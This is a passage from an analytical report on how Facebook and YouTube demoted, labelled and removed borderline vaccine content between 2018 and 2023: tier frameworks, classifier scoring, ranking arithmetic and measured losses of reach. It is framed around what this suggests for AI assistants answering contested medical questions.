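# Reduced reach without removal: what the demotion of borderline vaccine posts suggests for AI assistants answering contested medical questions

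## Background: removing, demoting and labelling health claims

Content moderation is how a social media company handles posts it would rather not carry. Most public argument about it concerns deleted posts and accounts. From 2019 to 2023, Facebook also used a less visible method on posts about vaccines. It left up many that broke no rule but showed them to fewer people. YouTube and other platforms took related measures.

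People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many of the same vaccine questions. The companies that build these assistants have to decide how the assistants respond when a medical claim is publicly disputed. Declining to discuss the claim is the bluntest option, and it has some of the drawbacks of deleting a post. Whether the platforms' middle course is a useful model depends on exactly what the platforms did, so this section describes that first.

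### What a platform can do with a post

Facebook's software sorts each user's feed by engagement, meaning roughly how likely that user is to click, like, comment, share or keep looking, rather than by when friends posted. In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) described layers of machine-learning models that cut thousands of candidate posts down to a few hundred and rank them using what the user has recently followed, liked or responded to. *Facebook Feed AI system*, a later description from Meta (the company's name since October 2021), describes how a lightweight model picks about 500 posts, further models predict how much the user will value each one, and the system turns the predictions into a relevance score and sorts by it.

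Meta explains in its notes on ranking that one of the predictions it uses to rank posts is whether a post is "problematic" and should reach fewer people. This prediction is combined with the others to set the final order, which makes limiting a post technically easy. Gillespie (2022) points out in *Do Not Recommend?* that a recommendation system mostly adds up reasons to show something, and that reasons not to show it can be included in the same calculation.

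A company that dislikes a post has three broad choices, which Facebook called "remove, reduce, and inform". Two of its executives, Rosen and Lyons (2019), date the strategy to 2016 in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*.

Removal deletes a post or the account behind it. Demotion leaves the post online but lowers its place in feeds, recommendations or search results. Anyone who looks for a demoted post can still open it, comment on it and share it. Demotion reduces the post's reach, which is either the number of times people see it or the number of people who see it.

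Labelling adds information to a post but does not by itself change where the post appears. Some labels dispute the post, with a warning and a link to a fact-checker's article. Others give general information without disputing the post. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes "neutral labels" that Meta attached to COVID-19 posts. These carried general statements, such as a caution about unapproved treatments, and a link to official information.

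When one of Facebook's outside fact-checking partners rated a post false, the company both demoted and labelled it, then used software to find copies. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) reports that in March 2020 Facebook used about 4,000 fact-checking articles to put warnings on about 40 million posts. Such posts are flagged content, meaning that a fact-checker has rated the claim false or misleading. Borderline content may never have been seen by a fact-checker. A classifier, which is a program that scores how likely a post is to belong to a given category, picks it out because it comes close to breaking a rule.

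In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave one reason for not tightening the rules to delete borderline posts too. He argued that wherever the company draws the line, posts near it get more engagement, even from people who later say they disliked them, so a stricter rule would only move the rise in engagement to posts near the new line. Gillespie doubts this theory of human taste and notes that Zuckerberg's accompanying charts look mathematical but are not. In background conversations, platform staff gave Gillespie less noble reasons for demotion. They said it attracts fewer accusations of censorship than deletion does and suits material that is hard to define or changes quickly. Gillespie infers that it also lets a platform keep earning money from the users who seek the material out.

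In October 2020, Facebook gave another reason for leaving vaccine hoaxes online. A spokesperson told Fortune that deleted rumours would still circulate elsewhere, "even around the dinner table", and that leaving them up allowed the company to add context (Abril, 2020, *Facebook defends decision to leave anti-vaccine posts untouched*). This is a better argument for labels than for demotion, because fewer people see the label on a demoted post. But it is also the argument that applies most directly to AI assistants, because a person whom an assistant turns away can ask somewhere else and may get a worse answer there.

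### How the policies developed, 2018 to 2021

Facebook publicly set out its demotion policy in the spring of 2018. In *The Three-Part Recipe for Cleaning up Your News Feed*, Lyons (2018) said that the company would use ranking to limit material that broke no rule but that users had said they did not want, such as clickbait and sensationalism. Facebook also ranked false news lower instead of deleting it because, as Lyons (2018) stated in *Hard Questions*, it did not violate the Community Standards, the company's rules for what may stay on the site.

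YouTube followed in January 2019, announcing that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or that "could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were phony miracle cures, flat-earth claims and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. It expected the change to affect less than one percent of its content, starting with a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos stayed up and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to the channel's existing subscribers. YouTube was applying a higher standard to recommending a video than to hosting it.

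Vaccines became a named target in March 2019, when *Combatting Vaccine Misinformation* (Bickert, 2019) announced that Facebook would lower the ranking of groups and Pages that spread vaccine misinformation, remove them from recommendations and search suggestions, and reject advertisements containing the same claims. In this first version of the policy, Facebook acted against hoaxes that the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and similar bodies had publicly identified. The penalty applied to the whole group or Page, including whatever else its members posted.

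Within months, Facebook relied less on the list of hoaxes identified by health organisations. In June 2019 it began to demote posts with exaggerated or sensational health claims. Fortune (2019) observed that this change could also affect sensational anti-vaccine posts that no health organisation had listed. Facebook had begun to consider how a post presented its claim as well as whether the claim was true.

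Facebook introduced deletion during the pandemic, as part of a two-tier system for false claims about COVID-19 that it adopted in March 2020. The company would remove falsehoods that could contribute to imminent physical harm. It would send other doubtful claims to fact-checkers, then demote and label whatever they rated false. The D.C. Attorney General's office (2024) reconstructed this system in a consumer-protection investigation. Vaccine hoaxes fell in the second tier until 3 December 2020, about seven weeks after the dinner-table defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook says it will remove COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2020), the company would now remove claims about the new vaccines that public health experts had debunked, such as the claim that they contained microchips.

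In February 2021 Facebook extended its list of removable claims to vaccines in general, adding, among others, the claim that vaccines cause autism. In its March announcement of a vaccination campaign, Facebook (2021) reported that under the longer list it had removed a further 2 million pieces of content, most of which it had previously labelled with warning screens.

The content that remained on the site was harder to deal with because much of it was not false. Dwoskin (2021), in *Massive Facebook study on users' doubt in vaccines*, gave the example of a comment expressing worry about side effects that were more severe than expected. Such a comment may alert health authorities to a real problem, but it may also frighten other people out of a vaccination that would protect them. Facebook's head of health, Kang-Xing Jin, conceded that month that posts about vaccines do not divide cleanly into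 helpful and harmful.

Facebook responded by demoting more posts. In March it extended demotion to vaccine posts that fact-checkers had rated "Missing Context", and said it planned to label every post about COVID-19 vaccines. The company also began to demote posts and comments that broke no rule, though it is not clear exactly when. Documents published by the activist group Project Veritas in May 2021, and described by The Washington Times (2021), refer to a system for demoting vaccine-hesitant comments that was running on 1.5% of Facebook and Instagram accounts. By December 2021 Facebook said on its help pages that it would reduce the distribution of content that broke no rule but was misleading or sensational in a way "likely to discourage vaccinations", as the D.C. Attorney General's office records. Meta called this category borderline vaccine content, and its staff sorted such posts into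 internal tiers.

Meta stopped demoting borderline vaccine content in June 2023, according to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*.

### How an AI assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant writes its own answers rather than ranking other people's posts in a feed. Its developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on judgements, from people or other models, about which of several answers is better. This second stage shapes much of how the assistant handles a vaccine question, including how cautious it sounds, how readily it corrects the user and when it suggests seeing a doctor. A company that builds a product on the model can add written instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. A hospital, for example, might instruct it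 to refer all questions about doses to a nurse. Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they search for outside documents and add passages from them to the text the model works from. The model then writes the reply a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it.

A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines to answer a question or carry out a request. Developers can train or instruct a model to refuse certain requests, or use a separate classifier to block them before they reach the model. Some refusals politely refer the person to a doctor without answering the question, which leaves them in much the same position as a flat refusal would.

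### Four kinds of contested claim

A contested medical claim is a health claim that people publicly dispute, whether or not the evidence is settled. This deliberately broad definition covers at least four situations that call for different handling.

Some health claims are still contested even though settled evidence shows they are false. The claim that vaccines contain microchips is one example.

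Some health claims are true but misleading as presented. A post might correctly count the deaths in the weeks after vaccination but leave out how many people of the same ages would have died in those weeks anyway. Participants in a February 2021 Meta study counted such posts as misinformation. The D.C. Attorney General's office faults Meta for never explaining how it told "false" from "misleading", although the difference could decide whether a post was removed, demoted or left alone.

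Some claims are scientifically unsettled because competent researchers disagree or the studies do not yet exist. Facebook's experience shows the risk of removing such claims. On 8 February 2021 it added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to its removal list, though investigators had not settled the question. It took the claim off the list on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations" into the origin of the virus.

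The last situation is a dispute about values or policy, such as whether an employer should require vaccination or whether a religious objection should exempt someone. Evidence can inform these questions but can't settle them. Yet the content that Meta's researchers called vaccine-hesitant could include religious objections to vaccination alongside alarmist exaggeration.

The boundaries are not sharp, and rewording can carry a claim across them. Three sample questions will serve as test cases:

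- Does the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) cause autism? The claim that it does is false and settled.
- Can mRNA COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle? They can, rarely, and the bare fact easily misleads.
- Should a healthy young adult have a yearly COVID-19 booster? The answer depends partly on unsettled evidence and partly on how one weighs small risks and benefits.

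A flat refusal would treat all three alike. Demotion gave platforms an option between carrying a post as usual and deleting it, but they designed it for people who were not looking for such content. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* still describes one aim as making content "difficult to encounter for people who aren't actively trying to see it". Someone who types a question about autism into an assistant is actively looking. Should the assistant still treat such claims in graded ways instead of refusing, by hedging (wording an answer with less than full confidence), preferring some sources to others, or discussing a claim without promoting it?

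## How Facebook decided which vaccine posts were borderline

To identify borderline vaccine content, Facebook staff wrote a policy that sorted posts into tiers by how strongly they might discourage vaccination. A classifier scored posts and comments, and human raters decided the cases it couldn't. Facebook used the score to decide whether to demote an item.

Facebook published only parts of this policy, and most of what outsiders know comes from two disclosures made for nearly opposite reasons. In May 2021 Project Veritas presented leaked documents from Facebook employees as proof that the company was suppressing honest opinion. In October 2024 the D.C. Attorney General published about twenty redacted internal studies to show that Meta had left more material discouraging vaccination online than its users had reason to expect. Both sets of documents describe much the same system, which is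 a good reason to believe them on the basics.

### What the tiers covered

Facebook's removal rule covered only certain categories of anti-vaccine claim, so many other false or exaggerated claims stayed up, as the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact noted. The tier policy covered posts that the removal rule did not reach, and unlike that rule it did not require a claim to be false. Its purpose, according to one of the studies that the D.C. Attorney General published, was to "identify and tier categories of non-violating content" that could contribute to people delaying or refusing a vaccine. The researchers said one reason for the work was outside criticism that Facebook was letting misleading vaccine content circulate.

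Facebook's researchers first called this material "vaccine-hesitant" (VH) and later "B2V", short for "barriers to vaccination". The later name fits the policy better because the policy was about how posts affected readers, whereas "hesitant" describes the attitude of the person posting.

The attorney general's report describes four tiers. The highest was for content most likely to discourage vaccination, including posts that discussed concerns in "exaggerated, conspiratorial, or sensational terms". Facebook's researchers named the activist group Children's Health Defense as one source of B2V content because it exaggerated the risks of vaccines. But B2V also included posts from people who were uneasy about how new the vaccines were.

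The leaked version was called the "Borderline Vaccine Framework". Two partisan outlets quoted it at some length. The New American's *Project Veritas Exposes Facebook Censorship of Posts Promoting “Vaccine Hesitancy”* covers the upper tiers, and Jaeger's *Project Veritas releases more documents revealing Facebook's censorship of vaccine-critical content* covers the lowest.

- Tier 0 was content that broke an explicit Facebook rule, and so was not borderline at all.
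- Tier 1 was "Alarmism & Criticism".
- Tier 2 was "Indirect Vaccine Discouragement". It included "shocking stories" about side effects, and arguments that falling case numbers or natural herd immunity made vaccination unnecessary. Posts celebrating a refusal to be vaccinated also belonged here.
- Tier 3 was objection or scepticism based on personal belief, whether about liberty, religion, politics or the way companies had developed the vaccines. Objections to vaccine passports went here too.

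The Tier 2 definition included "potentially or actually true events or facts that raise safety concerns", so a post that accurately described a side effect could qualify. Facebook's staff ordered the tiers by potential harm and by how much context a reviewer would need to judge that harm. A post could therefore be placed in a lower tier because it seemed less harmful or because it was harder to assess.

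The two accounts describe the policy's purpose in almost the same words, and both list alarmism as the most serious category of content that broke no rules. The Federalist's *Facebook Is Censoring COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021) also quotes a leaked memo about the chance to "remove barriers to vaccination", the phrase behind the later name B2V. Facebook did not dispute the documents, but replied that it had "proactively announced this policy" on its blog and help pages. This overstated what it had disclosed, because in its March 2021 announcement Facebook mentioned neither tiers nor true stories about side effects.

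The attorney general's office counted four tiers and described them all as non-violating, whereas the press accounts of the leak name only three below Tier 0. Facebook may have revised the scheme, or the office may have included Tier 0 in its count.

More importantly, the accounts differ on how far down the tiers demotion went. Project Veritas claimed that Facebook "filtered" Tier 3 as well. The D.C. Attorney General found only that Meta eventually listed some categories from the top two tiers on the help page that announced its demotion policy. The evidence is therefore fairly good that Facebook chose to demote alarmism and at least some indirect discouragement. The evidence that it demoted religious objections or opposition to mandates is much weaker, and Facebook may have classified those posts without penalizing them.

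### From a written policy to a score

To apply a policy to millions of comments a day, a company usually has people label a sample of posts, then trains a classifier to predict which label a new post would get. The leaked system gave each comment a "VH score". According to Fox News' *James O'Keefe reveals bombshell docs showing Facebook 'demoting' users*, the software looked for key terms, and human raters judged the comments it could not classify.

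Facebook then demoted the comment or left it alone. One of the employees told Project Veritas that the penalty for a comment was a "position change", which presumably means a lower place in the thread, but he could not say how large the change was. He was a data-centre technician and did not build ranking systems, so his account of the mechanics deserves less weight than the documents he copied.

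The leaked test focused on comments on health authorities' pages. The Washington Times counted nearly 3.8 billion Facebook and Instagram accounts in total, so the 1.5% in the test came to roughly 57 million. The Federalist reported that the system was already live globally. Both can be true if Facebook drew the 1.5% from many countries.

Facebook started with health authorities because its researchers believed that comments change how much readers trust the post above them, and that they do much more damage when the post comes from an official health body. According to one of the internal documents that Gizmodo published, WHO and UNICEF had declined to use free advertising from Facebook because they did not want to encourage the anti-vaccine commenters who swarmed their pages.

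Someone also has to choose how high a score must be to trigger a penalty. Gizmodo's summaries include a 2020 proposal to demote a post automatically if it was at least a 60% match with known COVID-19 hoaxes, but to require human review before removing anything. It isn't clear whether Facebook adopted the proposal, which concerned hoaxes rather than the tiers, but it shows how staff thought about the trade-off. If 60% can be read as a probability, about four in ten of the posts right at the threshold would not have been hoaxes. The team was willing to accept that error rate for demotion because demotion is a milder penalty than removal. But a lower threshold also penalizes more people who did nothing to earn it.

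### How well detection worked

In early 2021 Facebook's software was poor at detecting vaccine hesitancy in comments. On 2 March an employee wrote that the company's ability to do so was "bad in English" and "basically non-existent elsewhere", according to *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, an Associated Press investigation published by WHYY.

The scale of the problem was large, though Facebook's staff produced several different figures for it:

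| Internal estimate | What it counted | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 41% | Comments on English-language vaccine posts that risked discouraging vaccination | Mother Jones' *Facebook’s Own Research Confirms It Is a Hotbed of Vaccine Denial*, citing the Wall Street Journal |
| 50% | Vaccine-hesitant comments on English-language vaccine posts | The Verge's *Eight things we learned from the Facebook Papers* |
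| Up to 60% | Comments on vaccine posts that were anti-vaccine or reluctant | WHYY |
| 67% | Anti-vaccine comments in a random sample covering two weeks | Gizmodo |

These figures shouldn't be averaged, because the samples and definitions differ. Those counted by the company's own software are also less reliable, because its accuracy was poor. Still, even the lowest estimate is about two comments in five. The Daily Beast reported that researchers estimated users saw such comments 775 million times a day.

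An outside study found a lower rate than Facebook did. According to The Verge, First Draft News, a group that researched misinformation, reported in May 2021 that one in five comments on vaccine stories from several large news outlets contained anti-vaccine misinformation. The Verge suggested that First Draft may have underestimated the problem. Another possible explanation is that First Draft counted misinformation while Facebook counted comments that discouraged vaccination. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but such a gap would appear if many discouraging comments contained nothing false.

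Facebook's software missed some anti-vaccine content and wrongly flagged some pro-vaccine content. Gizmodo reported that one post declaring that the vaccines "are all experimental & you are in the experiment" reached three million views and 53,000 shares after the software misidentified its language as Romanian. In an internal test on a sample post, the software was 20% more likely to flag pro-vaccine comments as "problematic" than anti-vaccine ones. That flag may not have been the VH score. Gizmodo's summary gives no cause, but it may be that people rebutting a rumour tend to repeat its words, which would cause errors in any system that relies heavily on key terms.

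Facebook was also slow to use the detection tools it had. The Verge found that a team had built automated flagging for misinformation, but that as of March the company was not using it to demote anti-vaccine comments. One employee suggested switching off comments on vaccine posts until detection improved, but Facebook did not act on the suggestion. By May the 1.5% test was running. According to The New American, the people behind it called the algorithm the only tool they then had against the prevalence of hesitant comments, and said they would use better detection when it became available. In October, Facebook introduced new rules for demoting comments.

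Facebook had detailed categories for speech that discouraged vaccination well before it had software that could apply them reliably. This makes it hard to tell from the policy who lost reach. Many alarmist comments must have escaped demotion, especially in languages other than English, and some people who had written nothing alarmist may have been demoted.

### A small number of authors

Dwoskin reported that Facebook's researchers divided the company's US users, groups and Pages into 638 segments and found that ten of them contained half of all vaccine-hesitant content. In the segment with the most such content, 111 accounts produced half of the vaccine-hesitant content that people viewed. The D.C. Attorney General gives this as 0.016% of the accounts that wrote such posts in the segment, which implies that there were roughly 700,000 of these accounts.

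People have often overstated this finding. The Associated Press described the 111 as 0.016% of Facebook accounts, and Jaeger wrote as if they were behind half of most vaccine-hesitant posts. The result measures views within one segment, and an account with a huge following can collect half the views without writing nearly half the posts. The researchers themselves wrote that users with many followers got the kind of distribution a Page gets, without comparable scrutiny.

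The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced a separate and more famous estimate, which attributed up to 73% of a sample of anti-vaccine content on Facebook to twelve people. Bickert (2021), in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, replied that there was no evidence for this and that focusing on so few people was a distraction. The internal research does not confirm the 73% figure, but it makes the claim about distraction look weak, because Facebook's staff had found months earlier that a few accounts could dominate what people saw.

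If a handful of accounts produce most of what people see, a company can review those accounts by hand, which takes far fewer judgements than scoring every comment. Facebook already reduced the distribution of accounts that repeatedly shared debunked claims. However, fact-checkers had to find something false before that penalty applied, so an account that posted only true but frightening stories would not have triggered it.

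### Sorting four posts

Four invented posts show how the leaked framework would work. The last column is a best guess at how Facebook would have treated each post in mid-2021, assuming its software detected the post.

| Post | Is it false? | Tier | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The vaccine puts a microchip in your arm." | Yes | 0 | Removal |
| "We're all lab rats and they will never tell us what this shot does. Wake up." | Mostly rhetoric, so hard to check | 1 | Demotion |
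| "Four days after my second dose I was in hospital with myocarditis. My cardiologist thinks the vaccine caused it." | No | 2 | Demotion |
| "I've had both shots, but no employer should be able to demand proof." | It makes no medical claim | 3 | Unclear |

The microchip post is easy to classify, and a rule against false claims would cover it too. Such a rule would probably not apply to the lab-rat post, because that post contains almost no factual claims.

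The two approaches would treat the myocarditis post differently. Even if every word of it is true, it is a story about a frightening side effect, and the framework put such stories in Tier 2 whether or not they were true. If the writer added "I'd still have it again", the facts would be the same but the likely effect on readers would change, and a human rater might well leave the post alone. The New American pointed out that, in the month of the leak, the CDC was itself investigating reports of heart inflammation in adolescents who had received the Pfizer vaccine.

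The post about employers comes from a vaccinated person and might even encourage others. It lands in Tier 3 because of its subject.

### Judging by effect or by falsity

The case for judging posts by their effect is that true posts can also do harm. An accurate story might frighten a seventy-year-old out of a vaccine that would have protected them. A rule against falsehood is also easy to get around, for instance by giving an accurate count of deaths after vaccination but leaving out the normal death rate. Dwoskin reported that Facebook's researchers thought this sort of content might do substantial harm even though it broke no rule, but they called the research very early.

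In a memo on "harmful non-violating narratives", which Gizmodo summarised, a Facebook employee conceded that doubt is normal and that removing individual posts for it was "not defensible". But the same employee cited estimates that between 25% and 50% of the vaccine content people saw was hesitant. On this view, the problem is the total amount of hesitant content rather than any single post. Demotion suits this view because it can reduce how much of that content people see without declaring any one post unacceptable.

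The main objection is that this penalises true speech for its possible effects. Someone accused of posting a falsehood can check the claim and then correct it or dispute the verdict, but whoever wrote the myocarditis post has nothing to correct. The complaint is about how strangers might react, which Facebook inferred from how closely a post resembled categories that its staff expected to discourage vaccination. It did not measure the reaction to each post, and the staff's expectations may have been wrong. Meta (2022) acknowledged to the Oversight Board that some experts think people do better with a fuller discussion that lets them weigh the information themselves, even as it defended its policy of slowing the spread of misinformation that did not meet its threshold for removal.

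The test also applied only to posts that could discourage vaccination. A post claiming that the vaccines have no side effects at all would be false, but no tier covered it because it discourages nobody. This asymmetry follows from judging speech by its effect on vaccination, which requires a company to have already decided what people ought to do. That decision was fairly safe for older adults in the spring of 2021, but it is much less safe for a healthy young adult wondering about a yearly booster, because the test would then favour one side of an open question.

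Like Tier 2, Meta's advertising rule *Vaccine Discouragement* targets content that discourages vaccination. It bars advertisements that describe permanent side effects "unless these side effects are proven", an exception Tier 2 lacked. Adding one would have protected accurate posts about established risks while still allowing Facebook to demote alarmism. It would have helped the myocarditis patient less in May 2021, when the link to vaccination was still under investigation and early reports were most useful.

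## How a ranking penalty lowers reach, and by how much

When Facebook identified a vaccine post as borderline, it lowered the score that determined the post's place in people's feeds. How much reach the post lost depended on how high its score had been and how many viewers were sharing it. Facebook and YouTube released few figures on the effects, so much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and research using public data.

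### From score to position

Facebook personalised the feed for more than two billion people (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021, *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*), so the same post had a different relevance score for each of them.

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) describes the core of that score as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that from 2017 an emoji reaction such as "angry" counted five times as much as a like.

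Suppose, for simplicity, that only likes and emoji reactions count, and that a reaction counts five times as much as a like. A user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2% chance of giving it an emoji reaction, so the photo scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20. The same user has a 4% chance of liking an alarming vaccine post and an 8% chance of reacting angrily to it, so that post scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.44. The user is equally likely to respond to either one, but the vaccine post ranks higher. If Facebook halves the vaccine post's score to 0.22, it still ranks above the photo and drops only below posts that score between 0.22 and 0.44.

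Nieman Lab (2021) reported from leaked documents that halving a bad post's score on Facebook usually pushed it far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. One employee worried about "civic demotions not working."

If a penalty moves a post far down the feed, the post can lose nearly all its views there, because most people stop scrolling well before the end. Narayanan cites Instagram's figure that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

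### Where the penalty applies

Gillespie points out that a company can reduce a post's reach either when its system gathers candidate posts or when the system ranks them. If the company leaves a post out of the candidates, the system never recommends it. If the company only ranks the post lower, someone whose interests closely match it may still see it near the top. The company can also limit either measure to some users, for example by age or region. Gillespie thinks Facebook ranked posts lower rather than excluding them, but bases this on a Facebook executive's remark that may not have been carefully worded.

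The effect also depends on which part of the site the penalty covers:

- In the feed, a demoted post appears lower down. Friends and followers can still scroll to it, or find it on the page of whoever posted it.
- In recommendations, the company stops suggesting a video, group or Page to people who don't already follow it. Subscribers may still get it.
- In search, the company can rank a result lower or raise others above it. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* describes the latter for vaccine searches, where the company tried to put videos from public health institutions first.
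- In comments, the company moves a comment down the thread, where fewer readers get to it.

Facebook could also penalise everything an account posted. It already did this to Pages, groups and websites, and in 2021 it extended the penalty to individuals (Facebook, *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*, 2021).

Meta rarely said how large a penalty was. It published a list of roughly three dozen types of demoted content, but the Benton Institute's *Facebook is starting to share more about what it demotes* noted that the list did not give the loss of reach for any of them. Meta says only that the reduction may vary with factors such as the poster's past violations and the confidence of its systems' predictions.

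*Debunked Fake News Still Being Shared Despite Facebook's Promises* (White, 2018) reports Facebook's figure that a link flagged by fact-checkers lost 80% of its reach. The Louisiana Attorney General, who was suing over government pressure on platforms, released emails about a viral Tucker Carlson video that Facebook "demoted 50%" for seven days pending a fact-check. The 80% is a loss of reach, but the 50% may be a cut in the video's ranking score, in which case the video could have lost almost all of its views in the feed or almost none.

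Meta has since dropped much of this system. In October 2023, four months after it stopped demoting borderline vaccine content, it limited the demotion of other borderline posts to people who prefer not to see them. In July 2025 it also dropped its guidelines on sensationalist health content and on repeat violators, according to its change log.

### Zuckerberg's case for penalising posts near the line

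If Zuckerberg was right that posts near the line of what is allowed get more engagement wherever that line is drawn, a feed that ranks by engagement will show those posts to more people. A ranking penalty has to overcome that advantage, which also gives anyone who wants an audience a reason to post as close to the line as possible.

Zuckerberg called this "a basic incentive problem" in the November 2018 note, which appears in full in an email that the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released. He wrote that the pattern held for almost every category of content, including revealing photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that stopped short of hate speech. Facebook planned to reverse the pattern by distributing posts less as they became more sensational.

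Gillespie, who doubts the theory, adds that treating the pattern as human nature lets Facebook act responsibly without admitting any responsibility for the demand. Zuckerberg's note cites internal research but gives no figures from it, so outsiders can't determine whether the theory is right. YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, contradicted Zuckerberg, denying that extreme content gets more engagement. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) agree with Zuckerberg in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, although part of their evidence is his own statement.

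Even if the argument is sound, it applies to only some of Facebook's vaccine tiers. It gives Facebook a good reason to demote alarmist posts, whose authors may be exaggerating to get attention, but a much weaker reason to demote a sober account of a side effect.

### The arithmetic of spread

A penalty on one post also affects people who would never have seen it in the original poster's network. Suppose that 1,000 people see a post first and that each view leads, on average, to *r* further views, because some viewers share it. Those 1,000 × *r* views lead to 1,000 × *r*² more, and so on. As long as *r* is below 1, the total is:

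1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *r*)

Now suppose that a penalty halves *r*:

| *r* before | Total views before | *r* after | Total views after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 0.4 | about 1,667 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 0.1 | about 1,111 | 11% |

The same penalty reduces the widely shared post's views by two-thirds and the other post's by only a ninth. In this model, demotion has the largest effect on posts that spread by resharing.

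In the table, the first 1,000 people still see the post. If the penalty halves that audience too, the totals fall to about 833 and 556, losses of 83% and 56%. So a post that few people share can lose a lot of reach, but only if the company also hides it from some of the poster's own followers.

When *r* is above 1, the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people, and a small change in the penalty can greatly change its reach. If *r* is 1.2, a 10% cut lowers it to 1.08 and the post still spreads, but a 20% cut lowers it to 0.96 and the post dies out. Narayanan ran a simulation with a similar threshold. The post still reached most of the network when the chance that a user would notice it in their feed fell by 10%, but its reach dropped tenfold when that chance fell by 20%. Narayanan warns that the specific numbers are not important, but the results show why a company could find it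 hard to predict a given penalty's effect.

A few viral posts get most of the attention on social media platforms. Narayanan cites research finding that fewer than one tweet in 100,000 got 1,000 retweets, and that the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos got 76% of its views. A company could therefore reduce reach considerably by penalising a few heavily shared posts.

Facebook's vaccine problem only partly fits this description. People rarely reshare comments, so demoting a comment mainly hides it from readers of that one thread. The 111 accounts that dominated one segment of users probably relied on large followings, so slowing reshares of their posts would have helped less than ranking them lower in their followers' feeds.

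### Facebook's ranking test

It is hard to measure how much a penalty reduced the reach of any single post. Who sees a post tomorrow depends on who saw it today, so, as Gillespie argues, there is no "normal" reach to compare its actual reach with. Narayanan cites a 2016 attempt to predict retweets in which the best model explained no more than half of the variation, so a post's low reach may be due to chance rather than a penalty.

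An experiment avoids this difficulty by changing the ranking for some users and looking at what they see. Facebook ran one in early 2021, and WHYY carried the fullest account. For more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines, researchers ranked vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of popularity. These users saw nearly 12% less content making claims that fact-checkers had debunked and 8% more from health authorities such as the WHO. They also had 7% fewer negative interactions on the site.

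Employees were delighted, and one asked whether there was any reason not to launch the change. Facebook shelved some of the study's suggestions and introduced others about a month later.

A 12% fall is modest for a change to the whole basis of ranking, but the test may well have understated the effect of changing every feed. The 6,000 users were a tiny fraction of the site, and most of their friends presumably still had the old ranking and shared as before. If Facebook had changed everyone's feed, fewer people would have seen each debunked post, fewer would have shared it, and the reductions would have compounded as in the arithmetic above.

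The result also measures something slightly different from the demotion Facebook later used on borderline posts. The researchers reordered vaccine posts in general, which raises good sources as well as lowering bad ones. The 12% figure counts only debunked claims, so it would leave out a true but frightening story. The published accounts don't give the length of the test or a margin of error.

An earlier outside check, DFRLab's *Measuring the Near-term Success of Facebook’s Anti-Vaxx Crackdown*, found that anti-vaccine content was still circulating widely and appearing in advertisements about two months after Facebook began demoting it in March 2019. This shows that the first version of the policy did not solve the problem, but it does not show how much more of this content would have circulated without the policy.

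### Independent studies of repeat offenders

Facebook's penalty for accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation was easier for outsiders to study because they could work out roughly when it applied. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger it. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* used this rule to compare engagement during likely penalty periods with engagement at other times. For a second sample of groups, it used the dates when administrators publicly complained that Facebook had reduced their groups' distribution.

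| Sample | Median change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Groups that announced a penalty | 16% lower per post |
| 138 groups identified from fact-checks | 31% lower per post |
| 275 websites with widely shared false articles | 41% lower per article |
| 168 websites, many with smaller audiences | 47% lower per article |

A comparison with earlier years makes it less likely that engagement with these accounts fell only because a burst of popular false posts had ended. Previous research by Théro and Vincent found that engagement with Facebook Pages fell by about half after two strikes in 2019 and 2020, while engagement with groups did not fall. Facebook did not apply the penalty to groups at scale until February 2021, and engagement with groups fell only then.

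The figures count likes, shares and comments because Facebook did not give researchers the number of views. The penalty dates are partly guesses, since the researchers did not have every fact-check that Facebook used. Wrong dates would mix periods with and without a penalty, so the true effect was probably larger than measured. The figures are not directly comparable with Facebook's 80% for a single flagged link, because they cover penalties on everything a group or website published.

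The groups' total engagement showed no downward trend across 2021. The websites' total fell from mid-2020, but so did sharing of the same sites on Twitter, which had no such partnership with fact-checkers. The penalty seems to have reduced these publishers' audience considerably while it applied, but not in the long run.

The groups also didn't change what they posted, which counts against Zuckerberg's argument about incentives. The median share of their links that went to low-credibility sites was about 10% both before and after Facebook notified them. They posted slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These administrators knew about the penalty, so secrecy can't explain why they didn't respond. Perhaps they cared more about the message than about the size of the audience. They also had an easier option than changing what they posted, since deleting the offending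 post could restore a group's distribution.

Outsiders can detect a penalty even more easily when it covers a whole category of publisher. Facebook lowered the ranking of news and "civic" content in several steps, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news became less visible over those years.

### YouTube's 70% and what outsiders found

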